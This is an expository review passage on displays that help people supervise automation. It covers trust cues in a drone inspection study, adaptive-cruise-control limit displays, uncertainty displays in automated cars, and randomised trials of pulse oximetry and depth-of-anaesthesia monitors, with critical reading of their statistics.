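At each checkpoint, participants either used the drone's automatic inspection or examined the image themselves. Okamura and Yamada told them that people are right about 75% of the time on average. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but its accuracy fell to 50% when a thunderstorm began after six checkpoints. An indicator in the corner of the screen always showed the current reliability of automatic inspection, and participants could also see and hear the storm.

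The software treated participants as overtrusting, and displayed or played a cue, if they chose automatic inspection when manual inspection was more accurate and had already done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. This rule applies Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence. Choosing automatic inspection shows that the participant expects it to do better, so the software only has to check whether that expectation is correct. One group never received a cue, and each of the others received one of four kinds.

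| Cue | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, storm | Accuracy in storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Animated drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Participants without a cue inspected only slightly more by hand when the storm came, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand during the storm than before it. Only the group with the written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", inspected significantly more by hand than the group without a cue. The written-message group was also significantly better at telling damaged roads from sound ones. Its higher overall accuracy could be due to chance, because accuracy did not differ significantly among the five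 groups (p = 0.18).

Okamura and Yamada compared a continuous indicator alone with the same indicator plus an occasional cue. Fröhlich and colleagues describe the cues as possibly more effective than a standard continuous display, but no group had only the cue, so the experiment supports only the narrower claim that adding a cue can help. It also counts against the idea that a continuous display is enough, because most people relied on a system that was no better than chance even though the indicator was accurate and always visible.

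Okamura and Yamada acknowledge that their participants might have learned to use the indicator with more time. The task lasted at most eight and a half minutes, and participants never found out whether an inspection had been correct. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots, by contrast, flew 28 approaches and could feel the aircraft respond.

The cue also needs more information than a confidence display does. The software must have estimates of how accurate the automatic system is at that moment and how accurate the person would be. Okamura and Yamada had set the system's accuracy themselves, and they estimated the person's in advance. If either estimate were wrong, an icing aid would interrupt pilots who were right to trust it, or fail to alert pilots who were wrong to trust it.

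Okamura and Yamada ran a second online experiment with 70 participants, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*. They found that a simple cue helped both people who trusted the drone too little and people who trusted it too much. The cues therefore do more than frighten people into working by hand. But the written message was close to an instruction, and participants may simply have obeyed it. Showing some participants the same message at random times would test this. If they switched just as often, the message would be working like a command display, with the same risk whenever it was wrong.

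## A continuous display for adaptive cruise control

A confidence figure shows how far to trust an automatic system at a given moment. When engineers know the system's limits in advance, a display can be more specific and show how close the system is to reaching one. Researchers have tested such displays in driving simulators with adaptive cruise control. Some of its limits are simple physical quantities, and the driver may have only seconds to act.

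### What adaptive cruise control cannot do

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a set speed on an open road. When its radar detects a slower car ahead, it slows down and keeps a set gap behind that car. The driver still steers, and must brake in situations the system can't handle.

One limit of adaptive cruise control (ACC) is its braking power. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) simulated a system modelled on that of a 2004 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. It could use at most a third of the car's braking power, which slowed the car at 0.28 g, or 0.28 times the acceleration due to gravity. In the most severe events, the car ahead braked at 0.75 g for one second. In that second, the car ahead slows by about 7.4 metres per second and the car using ACC by only about 2.7, so the gap is then closing at almost 5 metres per second.

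The other limit is the radar. Heavy rain weakens its signal, and when ACC can no longer detect the car ahead, it speeds up towards its set speed.

Drivers often do not know these limits. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study in which drivers approaching a stopped queue failed to intervene because they believed that ACC would deal with it. In a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), only two of the early adopters who took part understood that the ACC in their own car did not detect stopped vehicles. Drivers may not realise their mistake in time by watching the road, because the gap can change too gradually at first to notice.

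### A shape that sinks and grows

Seppelt and Lee designed their display with ecological interface design, the method behind the turbine displays at Halden. It occupied a 7-inch screen on the dashboard, about 8 degrees to the side of the driver's line of sight and 11 degrees away vertically. The screen showed a single shape with three features that changed continuously:

- Its vertical position followed time headway, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the driver's own speed. The shape sank as headway shortened, and left the screen when headway exceeded 7 seconds.
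- Its height followed the inverse of time to collision. Time to collision is the distance divided by the closing speed, so the inverse is the closing speed divided by the distance.
- Its width followed the closing speed.

The inverse of time to collision is better to display than time to collision itself. Time to collision is infinite when two cars travel at the same speed and falls to zero when they hit, whereas the inverse starts at zero and rises as the danger grows.

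If a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 20, its headway is 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 seconds. The closing speed is 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 seconds. The table compares this with other situations in which the driver is also travelling at 25 metres per second.

| Gap (m) | Speed of car ahead (m/s) | Headway (s) | Time to collision (s) | Inverse (per s) |
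|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 2.4 | 12 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.2 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 20 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 25 | 1.2 | None | 0 |

As the gap shrinks from 60 metres to 15, the shape sinks and grows taller, but its width stays the same. At 30 metres, headway is 1.2 seconds whether or not the gap is closing, so a gauge showing only headway would not distinguish a steady gap from one that will be gone in six seconds. The shape is taller and wider when the gap is closing.

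The shape was a triangle like a yield sign while the driver was closing on the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. A dashed line near the bottom of the screen marked a headway of 1.5 seconds, ACC's target gap. Two sloping dashed lines marked the 0.28 g braking limit. Once the shape crossed these lines, ACC was already braking as hard as it could. A driver watching the display would have seen the shape approach them.

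The shape on the display faded from bright yellow to grey as the rain got heavier. When rain caused the radar to lose the car ahead, the shape froze, then jumped to its correct position when the signal returned.

### Twenty-four drivers in traffic and rain

Seppelt and Lee, whose research Nissan helped to fund, tested the display with 24 drivers in a fixed simulator. One group had the display throughout and the other had no display. Each driver made four 20-minute drives, two under manual control and two with ACC, which they could switch on or off. One drive of each kind included spells of heavy traffic and the other spells of rain. The drivers also listened to messages about restaurants and answered questions about them aloud.

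Each ACC drive had 44 potential failures in 12 minutes of traffic or rain, about one every 16 seconds. A failure happened only if the driver had ACC switched on at the time. The failures ranged from barely perceptible to plainly threatening. In traffic, the car ahead braked harder than ACC could. In rain, the radar lost the car ahead for half a second to about five seconds.

In traffic, drivers with the display had no collisions and drivers without it had five. The display group braked in response to more of the failures, and had a longer gap left when they did. They also reacted about equally fast to failures of every severity, while drivers without the display reacted more slowly to more severe failures.

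The collision count is weaker evidence than Seppelt and Lee's p-value of 0.025 suggests. Their test treats the five collisions as independent and uses an approximation that is poor for so few events. An exact test gives p = 0.06, and the evidence would be weaker still if one driver had crashed more than once. The braking findings don't depend on these collisions and are better evidence that the display helped.

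Seppelt and Lee also conclude that the display led drivers to switch ACC off before they had to. To test this, they classified 163 switches from ACC to manual control, in rain and traffic combined. Each group made 49 switches classed as unsafe, when the gap was already short and closing fast. The display group made more safe switches (38 against 27), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The conclusion rests largely on one of eight categories, in which drivers in traffic took over before the hardest braking began. Drivers with the display did this nine times and drivers without it twice (p = 0.035). One such difference among eight comparisons could easily arise by chance.

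The instructions may have favoured the display too. Seppelt and Lee told all drivers to keep a 1.5-second headway and paid them a bonus for doing so. They argue that this could not bias the comparison because both groups had the same instructions. But only one group had an on-screen line marking 1.5 seconds, so some of that group's advantage may have come from having a gauge for the task that earned the bonus.

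In rain, the display had no significant effect on how drivers responded to failures. However, drivers in both groups tended not to use ACC in rain, so they encountered few failures and braked in response only 46 times in total. This is too little evidence to show that the display had no benefit in rain.

The display was also flawed in these conditions because it depended on the same radar as ACC. When the radar lost the car ahead, the shape froze while the real gap shrank, so the display was invalid for up to five seconds while ACC was failing. The frozen shape was itself a sign of the failure, but Seppelt and Lee think the fading colour hid it. The Royal Majesty's position figures had a similar weakness.

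Watching the display did not seem to slow drivers down on the restaurant task. In the rain drives, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds for those without it, and were no less accurate. However, the questions were spoken. A task on another screen would be a harder test because it would compete with the display for drivers' visual attention.

### Reliance recovered more slowly than reliability

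Within each spell of traffic or rain, the failures grew more severe until the midpoint and then eased symmetrically, so drivers met failures of the same severity while ACC was getting worse and while it was recovering. In both traffic and rain, they had ACC switched on for less of the time while it was recovering (p < 0.0001 for both). Trust in the pasteurisation plant's pumps had also been slow to return after a fault.

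Drivers were slow to switch ACC back on both with and without Seppelt and Lee's display. This is disappointing for the idea that a display could let people judge automation while they are not using it, because the display kept running during manual control and its sloping lines still showed whether the car ahead was braking harder than ACC could manage.

Drivers may have been reasonable to wait before re-engaging ACC. Each spell lasted only three or six minutes, and a driver who has just been frightened gains little from using ACC for the last minute. The second half of a spell also came later in the drive, when drivers had seen more failures of every size.

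Between failures, drivers used ACC about two-thirds of the time on average, with no significant difference between the two groups. The display does not seem to have discouraged drivers from using ACC in general, though 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Informing drivers and warning them

Seppelt and Lee suggest in their abstract that "informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers". Their experiment could not test this because it compared a continuous display with no display, and neither group had warnings.

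Designers who favour warnings argue that a display should appear only when the automation fails, since constant information about a working system distracts the driver. A sound can also reach a driver who is looking elsewhere. In the NHTSA study, only one driver failed to respond to the alerts that ACC gave when a critical event exceeded its limits. But a warning comes late by design, and drivers learn nothing from it about the many times ACC came close to its limit and kept working. Seppelt and Lee expected a continuous display to help drivers learn what an approaching failure looks like.

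Bobbie Seppelt's dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), extended the idea by assessing sounds as well as graphics. *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) reports two simulator experiments with a total of 48 drivers. The first made the missing comparison, between ACC that gave discrete warnings and ACC that gave continuous information about its state relative to its limits. Drivers with continuous information relied on ACC more appropriately, acted before failures more often and understood the system better. In the second experiment, a display that combined graphics and sound did better than either alone.

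This result supports the original suggestion and adds the comparison it lacked, but it comes from the same two researchers and again from a fixed simulator. It also compares continuous information with warnings, although a car can have both. Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment had already shown that an occasional message can help people who ignore a continuous indicator. For cars that drive themselves for long stretches, the more important question is whether a continuous display helps drivers who will get a warning anyway.

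### Showing that an automated car is unsure

Cars with Level 3 automation steer, brake and accelerate by themselves while the driver does something else, but the driver must take over when alerted. These drivers are less prepared to take over than ACC users, who are at least steering. Several groups have tried to prepare Level 3 drivers by displaying the automation's level of uncertainty.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed drivers a symbol of a confused face with open palms in unclear situations. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision than drivers without it. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet reported trusting it more.

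In the same year, Helldin and colleagues displayed the car's competence as seven bars, like the signal strength on a mobile phone. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, but still took over faster. They could apparently use the bars to decide when it was safe to look away.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues measured the drawbacks more fully. They put 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while they searched for targets on a tablet. Some had a display showing a stylised heartbeat and its rate, which rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The display also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. Near the end of the drive, in thick fog, a stopped vehicle blocked the car's path. Seven seconds before the collision would happen,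 the car prompted every participant, with or without the display, to take over.

| | With display | Without display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s | Yes (p = 0.032) |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² | Yes (p = 0.010) |
| Time from request to first action | 2.09 s | 2.36 s | No |

Both groups reacted at about the same speed, but drivers with the display then avoided the vehicle with more time to spare and steered less abruptly, probably because they already knew what was around them. The share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points in the 40 seconds before the request, when the fog was thickest, compared with the 40 seconds before that. The other group's gaze did not change significantly, although they could see the same fog. Because both groups received the request, the experiment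 shows that continuous information can help drivers even when they also receive a warning.

The display also had clear drawbacks. Drivers who had it spent about 12% of the time before the request looking at it, and they rated the drive as taking significantly more effort. They also solved fewer search tasks, even in clear air when the heartbeat was slowest, whereas the display in Helldin and colleagues' study let drivers do more of other things. Many disliked having to keep checking the display for changes, and Kunze and colleagues doubt that people would do so for long in a car that was driving safely.

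The experiment's design also favoured the display, because the heart rate it showed depended only on the fog and the one emergency happened in fog. Kunze and colleagues modelled the emergency on real crashes into stopped vehicles. If a car failed to recognise a stopped vehicle on a clear day, this display would show a calm 50 beats a minute, and drivers who had learned to relax at 50 might be worse prepared than drivers with no display. Testing that case would require failures that the display did not predict.

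Some driving displays take much less attention. In the US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018), drivers in a simulator looked at displays of what their cruise control was tracking only about 2% of the time, and no glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds. Safety guidance commonly treats looking away from the road for more than two seconds as dangerous. However, those drivers were steering, and a display that people barely look at takes little attention partly because it can't give them much information.

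Other designs don't require drivers to look directly at a display, an approach Sarter's group used for mode changes in cockpits. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Kunze and colleagues tested a display for peripheral vision, adding vibration at the highest level of uncertainty. Drivers reported a lower workload than with a display they had to look at directly, and they took over control better. *Feeling Uncertain* itself tested a belt that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. When the car's sensors could not determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions. The 14 drivers understood this signal and used it when they needed it. It is more specific than a heartbeat because it shows drivers where the uncertainty is and therefore where to look.

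### Displays in the cars people buy

Perrier, Louw and Carsten write in *Usability testing of three visual HMIs for assisted driving* that studies of displays showing ACC's limits have had little effect on production cars. Production displays mostly show settings and modes, such as the chosen speed and gap and whether the system has detected a car ahead. Two ACC systems may have displays that look the same even though one works down to a standstill and the other hands back control below 20 mph. Perrier and colleagues designed a speedometer that marked the speeds at which ACC works and tested it with 23 drivers, with mixed results.

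Many newer cars combine ACC with automatic steering within the lane. This is Level 2 automation, which the driver must still supervise constantly. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat, with the instrument display of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class in view. Half of the participants saw a simple layout and the others saw a complex one. Half of the 80 also received a short introduction to the display beforehand.

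The introduction helped people recognise when the steering assistance had temporarily stopped, and why. Neither the introduction nor the choice of layout helped them recognise that ACC had detected a car ahead, had changed speed, or had failed to detect a car that was there. Rain caused this last failure in Seppelt and Lee's simulator. Mueller and colleagues conclude that basic training helps people detect notifications that may require action, but not information that is on the screen all the time. A continuous display shows information all the time, so their result suggests that keeping a state visible may not be enough to inform drivers of it.

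Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding*. They drew 45 displays based on those of well-known car brands, combining three pictures for ACC, five for steering assistance and three ways of showing whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. They then showed 1,080 people who had used Level 2 cars one display each and asked them who was controlling the speed and the steering.

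The pictures for ACC and steering assistance made no significant difference to the answers, which varied widely. None of the designs affected trust. Only the display about hands improved understanding:

| Display about hands | Answered correctly that hands must stay on the wheel |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| Icon of hands on a wheel | 87.8% |
| Icon with the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" | 94.4% |

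The words cut the error rate from 17.5% with no display to 5.6%. The survey's introduction had told every respondent that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, so the 17.5% had missed or forgotten this instruction. Drivers who had not read such an introduction might do worse.

The simulator results and these surveys conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues' pictures showed which functions were on, while Seppelt and Lee's shape showed how close ACC was to its limit. The surveys measured what people understood from still images or videos, while the simulator studies measured how people drove. Seppelt and Lee's drivers braked earlier with the shape even though they were never told which quantities moved it or what its lines meant. A growing triangle may prompt drivers to brake without teaching them how ACC works, and a questionnaire about their understanding would miss that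 effect.

The simulator drivers also had to watch for a failure every 16 seconds. Seppelt and Lee argue that testing with such frequent failures may understate the benefit of their display, because drivers who rarely meet failures rely on ACC more and need more help. But these drivers also have less reason to look at the display, which follows from Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. Only a study of long-term use on real roads could show which effect is larger.

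Kim and colleagues cite on-road studies of Level 2 cars, published between 2017 and 2020, in which some drivers believed the assistance was on when it was off. Some had failed to engage it properly, and others did not understand that it had disengaged. A driver who makes this mistake may be waiting for the car to steer when the driver needs to. Seppelt and Lee's shape would not correct the mistake, because it moves the same way whether ACC is on or off.

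## Patient monitors in randomised trials: pulse oximetry and depth of anaesthesia

Driving simulators can show whether a display makes people brake earlier, but not whether it prevents injuries in ordinary use. Hospital trials come closer to measuring that kind of outcome. An anaesthetist supervises a patient rather than a machine, but the work is similar because the patient's condition changes continuously, much of it is hidden, and monitors constantly display the hidden parts as numbers. Researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of patients to have such a monitor or not, then counted complications, deaths and patients who remembered their surgery.

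### A display that anaesthetists can hear

A pulse oximeter displays an estimate of the percentage of haemoglobin in a patient's arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. A clip shines red and infrared light through a fingertip, and haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The device uses the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat, because that part comes from arterial blood. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014), a review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, counts a reading below 90% as hypoxaemia, or too little oxygen in the blood.

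The oximeter also turns the reading into sound. The rate of the tones follows the heartbeat, and their pitch rises and falls with the oxygen level (*Are Anesthesiology Providers Good Guessers?*, 2019). An anaesthetist who is inserting a tube or talking to the surgeon can therefore hear a patient getting worse without looking at the screen. According to a 2026 review, *Pulse Oximetry—A Perioperative Perspective*, people in simulations detected changes faster with a variable pitch than with a fixed one.

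The tone represents the patient's state continuously, updating with every heartbeat, whereas the wrist vibrations that Sarter's group tested in cockpits signalled only mode changes. Its weakness is imprecision, since most people find it easier to hear a note drop than to identify it. The trials of patient outcomes compared using an oximeter with not using one, so they cannot show how much the tone contributed.

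### Twenty thousand surgical patients in Denmark

Moller and colleagues published by far the largest of these trials in 1993. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients in Denmark to monitoring with or without a pulse oximeter in the operating theatre and recovery room.

| | With oximeter (10,312 patients) | Without oximeter (10,490 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff detected low oxygen | 7.9% | 0.4% |
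| Left the recovery room with an order for extra oxygen | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Had one or more complications | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Died in hospital | 1.1% | 1.0% |

Staff with an oximeter found low oxygen in 818 patients, compared with 41 in the group without one. They responded by giving more oxygen and more often giving naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids on breathing. Yet neither complications nor deaths differed significantly between the groups. Staff found signs of a poor blood supply to the heart in fewer patients with an oximeter (12, compared with 26 without, p < 0.03), but this was one comparison among many, and the groups had similar numbers of cardiovascular complications after surgery.

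The twentyfold difference in detection overstates how much the oximeter helped patients, because it reflects the episodes staff found, not all those that occurred. Without an oximeter, staff relied on clinical signs and blood tests, so they presumably missed most episodes. To find out whether the display reduces episodes of low oxygen, researchers have to attach an oximeter to every patient and hide the readings from staff for some of them.

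Smaller trials found that low oxygen was less common when staff could see the pulse oximetry readings. Cote, Rolf and Liu (1991) monitored children during anaesthesia and found major drops in oxygen in 31 patients when they hid the readings and in 12 when they did not (p = 0.003). In a trial by Moller's group, reviewed by Pedersen and colleagues, low oxygen in the recovery room was between 1.5 and 3 times less common when staff could see the readings. All four links from a display to timely action were present in these trials, since staff who could see the readings shortened or prevented episodes.

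### Why less low oxygen did not mean fewer complications

Even then, a display can improve the outcome only if the state that people correct would otherwise have caused harm. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that raising a patient's oxygen level from marginal to satisfactory probably makes little difference. If so, most of the extra episodes that staff caught in Denmark would have passed harmlessly.

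A few might not have, but their effect would be very hard to see among all the other complications of surgery. Suppose that 8,000 of every 100,000 surgical patients have low oxygen, that one episode in 100 would lead to a complication, and that an oximeter prevents half of those complications. It then spares 40 people. If 9,400 patients would have had complications without it, 9,360 still do, and the rate falls from 9.40% to 9.36%. A trial would need about eight million patients in each group to detect that reliably. (These numbers are invented, apart from the rates of low oxygen and complications, which are close to those in the Danish trial.)

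A later trial by Ochroch and colleagues, also in Pedersen and colleagues' review, shows something like this dilution. It compared continuous oximetry with occasional checks in 1,219 ward patients after heart or chest surgery. Staff sent 6.7% of the continuously monitored patients back to intensive care, compared with 8.5% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.33). But 8 of the monitored patients went back because of lung problems, compared with 27 of the others (p = 0.002). Transfers for other reasons were slightly more common with monitoring, perhaps because the display made nurses more vigilant in general. Fourteen patients died in each group. Staff knew which patients had the monitor when they decided on transfers, so the lung result is suggestive at best.

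The Danish trial probably did not miss a large reduction in complications, since Pedersen and colleagues calculate that it could have detected a fall from 9.5% to 8%. The effect on deaths is less certain. A rough calculation from the published percentages is compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to over a third more.

Even so, 80% of the anaesthetists in the trial said in a questionnaire that they felt more secure with an oximeter, and 18% had been in a situation where they thought it helped to avoid a serious event. Some may have been right about their own patients, but an anaesthetist who sees oxygen fall, gives more and watches it recover cannot know what would have happened without the oximeter. Such reports are therefore a poor guide to outcomes, just as trust ratings are a poor guide to reliance.

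Oximeters became standard anyway, and Pedersen and colleagues doubt that anyone will run another large trial, since many anaesthetists would not now work without an oximeter. The 2026 review says that oximetry reduces complications and deaths, a stronger claim than these trials support. The trials took place in well-equipped Danish and American hospitals, so the claim may still be true where fewer staff watch each patient. *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems* (2025) describes audits in Malawi and Uganda that linked a lack of oximeters to missed episodes of low oxygen and slow responses. But hospitals that have oximeters probably differ from those without them in other ways, and the review calls its own evidence biased.

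### A number for depth of anaesthesia

Unconsciousness is harder to measure than blood oxygen, which a laboratory can check. Anaesthetists need a measure because many patients receive a muscle relaxant, which paralyses them so that the surgeon can work. If the anaesthetic is too light, these patients may wake but be unable to move or speak. Heart rate and blood pressure give some warning, but not reliably. About one or two in every thousand surgical patients later remember part of the operation, and in high-risk groups, such as people having heart surgery, the figure is nearer one in a hundred. Some patients who remember develop post-traumatic stress disorder.

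The bispectral index is a number from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from electrical activity picked up by a sensor on the forehead. *Bispectral index for improving intraoperative awareness and early postoperative recovery in adults* (2019), another Cochrane review, defines 0 as no detectable brain activity and 100 as awake. Anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. The software combines several features of the brain waves, including how their power is spread across frequencies and how often they are almost flat. The index has no units because it estimates a state rather than measuring a substance.

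### Three trials of patients who remembered surgery

Three randomised trials tested whether monitoring the index prevents patients from remembering events during surgery, which anaesthetists call awareness. This is distinct from the supervisor's situation awareness. All three trials recruited high-risk patients, interviewed them several times after surgery and counted confirmed cases of awareness.

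Myles, Leslie and colleagues (2004) reported the B-Aware trial in *Bispectral index monitoring to prevent awareness during anaesthesia*. In one group, the anaesthetist adjusted the drugs to keep the index between 40 and 60. The other group received routine care with the monitor off. Avidan, Zhang and colleagues (2008) reported the B-Unaware trial in *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*. Instead of routine care, its comparison group had a protocol in which the anaesthetist tracked the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath, with an alarm if it left a set range. Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011) repeated that comparison with about three times as many patients in the BAG-RECALL trial, reported in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*.

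| Trial | Comparison | Remembered surgery, index group | Remembered surgery, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Aware | Routine care | 2 of 1,225 (0.2%) | 11 of 1,238 (0.9%) |
| B-Unaware | Gas alarm | 2 of 967 (0.2%) | 2 of 974 (0.2%) |
| BAG-RECALL | Gas alarm | 7 of 2,861 (0.2%) | 2 of 2,852 (0.1%) |

B-Aware found an estimated 82% reduction in risk (p = 0.022), while the two later trials found no benefit. The index groups did about equally well in all three trials, but the rate in the comparison groups was 0.9% with routine care and 0.2% or less with a gas alarm. The trials had different patients and staff, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that their results conflict less than they first appear to. The index seems to be better than routine care and no better than an alarm on measured gas.

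The doses used in the trials support the same conclusion. Anaesthetists express gas concentration as a multiple of the level at which half of patients do not move in response to a surgical cut. In B-Aware's routine-care group, the median was 0.61 among patients who received gas. In the later trials, the gas alarm was set to sound below 0.7, and the average in both groups of B-Unaware was about 0.8. The figures are not fully comparable, because many B-Aware patients also received other anaesthetic drugs, but a gas alarm would probably have sounded for many patients in B-Aware's routine-care group.

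Alex Evers, who worked on B-Unaware, said in WashU's *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness* that B-Aware was "like having a control group that got no treatment". This criticism is fair if a hospital is choosing between two protocols. But for a hospital with no protocol, the question was whether the index would improve on its existing practice, and B-Aware tested that. The same choice of comparison affects other display studies, including Seppelt and Lee's first driving experiment, which had no group with warnings.

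Cochrane's reviews show how pooling trials with different comparators can hide the difference between them. The 2016 review, *Methods to prevent people waking during surgery and remembering surgical events*, combined nine trials of depth monitors regardless of comparator and found no effect (odds ratio 0.98, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.62). The 2019 review separated the comparisons and found that the index cut the odds of awareness by almost two thirds compared with clinical signs such as heart rate (odds ratio 0.36, 0.21 to 0.60). Compared with measuring anaesthetic gas, the odds ratio was 1.13 (0.56 to 2.26). The reviewers rated both results as low-certainty evidence.

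B-Aware's result was fragile. One more case in the index group would have raised its p-value to about 0.057. Adding possible cases to the confirmed ones gives 22 with the index and 27 without, and the difference is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.49), although most of the possible cases were dreams unrelated to surgery. The opposite imbalance in BAG-RECALL, seven cases with the index and two without, could also easily be due to chance.

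A gas alarm did as well as a display of the patient's brain activity, possibly because a reliable measurement of a cause can be more useful than an uncertain estimate of its effect. Like the signal behind the valve light at Three Mile Island, gas concentration is an input to the process, not its result. But the monitor measures the gas in the patient's breath, after it has reached the lungs, so it would reveal an empty or disconnected supply. The brain-activity index may also take up to a minute to respond when a patient is roused, according to WashU's *Device no better than cheaper alternatives for preventing intraoperative awareness*.

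When patients receive all their anaesthetic through a vein, there is no anaesthetic gas to measure, so the relevant comparison is between the bispectral index and routine care. *Bispectral index monitoring prevent awareness during total intravenous anesthesia* (2011), a multicentre trial in China, found less awareness when anaesthetists used the index.

### The index in people who were awake

The two patients who remembered surgery in B-Aware's index group illustrate different failures. One recalled a piece of cold metal going into his mouth, when the index read 79 to 82. The high reading was correct, but nobody acted on it in time. Most anaesthetists in the trial had left the monitor's alarm off. The other patient heard voices and the saw that opened her chest while the index read 55 to 59, which was inside the target range and would have reassured an anaesthetist who watched the display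 closely.

High readings are much more common than memories of surgery. In *Reduction in the incidence of awareness using BIS monitoring* (2004), the index stayed above 60 for at least four minutes in 19% of patients during induction and in 8% afterwards, but only 0.04% remembered anything. An alarm set at that limit would sound for hundreds of patients for each one who later reported awareness. Some of those patients may have been awake and forgotten it, so some of the alarms might be correct, but anaesthetists would seldom learn which.

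Peter Schuller and colleagues tested the index's validity in 2015. According to the ANZCTR, a clinical trials registry, the study's purpose was to check whether muscle relaxants alone could lower the index, as an earlier experiment had suggested. Ten volunteers received two different relaxants and no anaesthetic, so they were fully awake but paralysed, except for one forearm. A blood-pressure cuff kept the drugs out of that arm so that the volunteers could signal with it, according to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a specialist blog post.

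The index fell to about 80 and then, several minutes later, much further. The lowest values on the two monitors tested were 44 and 47, well inside the range for surgery. In some volunteers the index stayed below 60 for several minutes, and it did not recover fully until they could move again. Schuller and colleagues concluded that the monitor needs muscle activity as well as waking brain waves to show that someone is awake.

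Schuller and colleagues reported in 2023 that a competing monitor had the same weakness. They replayed each of the volunteers' recordings to it 30 times, and its two indices also fell.

This is a serious failure of validity because paralysis can make the monitor wrong in the very patients who depend on it. A patient who wakes without a muscle relaxant can move, which gives staff another way of finding out. Readouts from neural networks need the same kind of check against a known state.

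The experiment shows that the index can fail in this way, but it did not measure how often this happens during surgery. The ten volunteers had received no anaesthetic, so they differed from patients who have had some but not enough. Every patient in B-Aware was due to receive a relaxant, yet those monitored with the index did better than those given routine care. A display can therefore be badly wrong in one state and still help on average, perhaps because it prompts anaesthetists to give more anaesthetic before a patient reaches that state.

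### How many patients a rare event requires

Awareness is so rare that even these trials turned on a handful of people. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate of the event without the display and p₂ is the rate with it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the event is rare and the display halves its rate, the formula simplifies to about 47 ÷ p₁. The trial then needs about 70 events in total, however rare the event is.

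| Event | Rate without the display | Patients per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 8% | 550 |
| Remembering surgery, high-risk patients | 1% | 4,700 |
| Remembering surgery, all patients | 0.15% | 31,000 |
| Death possibly due to anaesthesia | 0.034% | 140,000 |

The last rate comes from the Danish oximetry trial, in which seven deaths among the 20,802 patients may have been due to anaesthesia, three with an oximeter and four without. Seven deaths are far too few to show whether oximeters prevent such deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* (2014) notes that no randomised trial of oximetry has been large enough to detect an effect on deaths around the time of surgery.

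Myles and colleagues kept B-Aware to about 2,500 patients by choosing people at high risk and planning to detect a tenfold reduction in awareness during anaesthesia, from 1% to 0.1%, which requires only about 1,100 patients per group. The trial could therefore easily have missed a smaller benefit, and its result may not apply to patients at ordinary risk.

Researchers can also measure more common outcomes. In *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention*, Kumar, Ekka and colleagues (2026) assigned 200 patients to anaesthesia guided by the index or by clinical signs. The index group needed about 23% less anaesthetic gas, and doctors could remove their breathing tubes about three minutes sooner. The trial was large enough to show these differences because every patient provided a measurement. Nobody in either group remembered surgery,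 and Kumar and colleagues concluded that the index did not reduce awareness. But at a rate of 0.15%, they could have expected only 0.3 cases among 200 patients even if the index had no effect.

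## Displays of an automated agent's plans, reasons and forecasts

Unlike a patient monitor, which can show only the patient's state, software that makes plans can also display its planned actions, the reasons for them and the results it predicts. Much of the research on such displays is military. The armed forces want one person to direct several uncrewed vehicles with the help of an automated agent (software that pursues goals with some independence). The agent proposes a plan, and the supervisor decides whether to accept it.

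### Three levels of information about an agent

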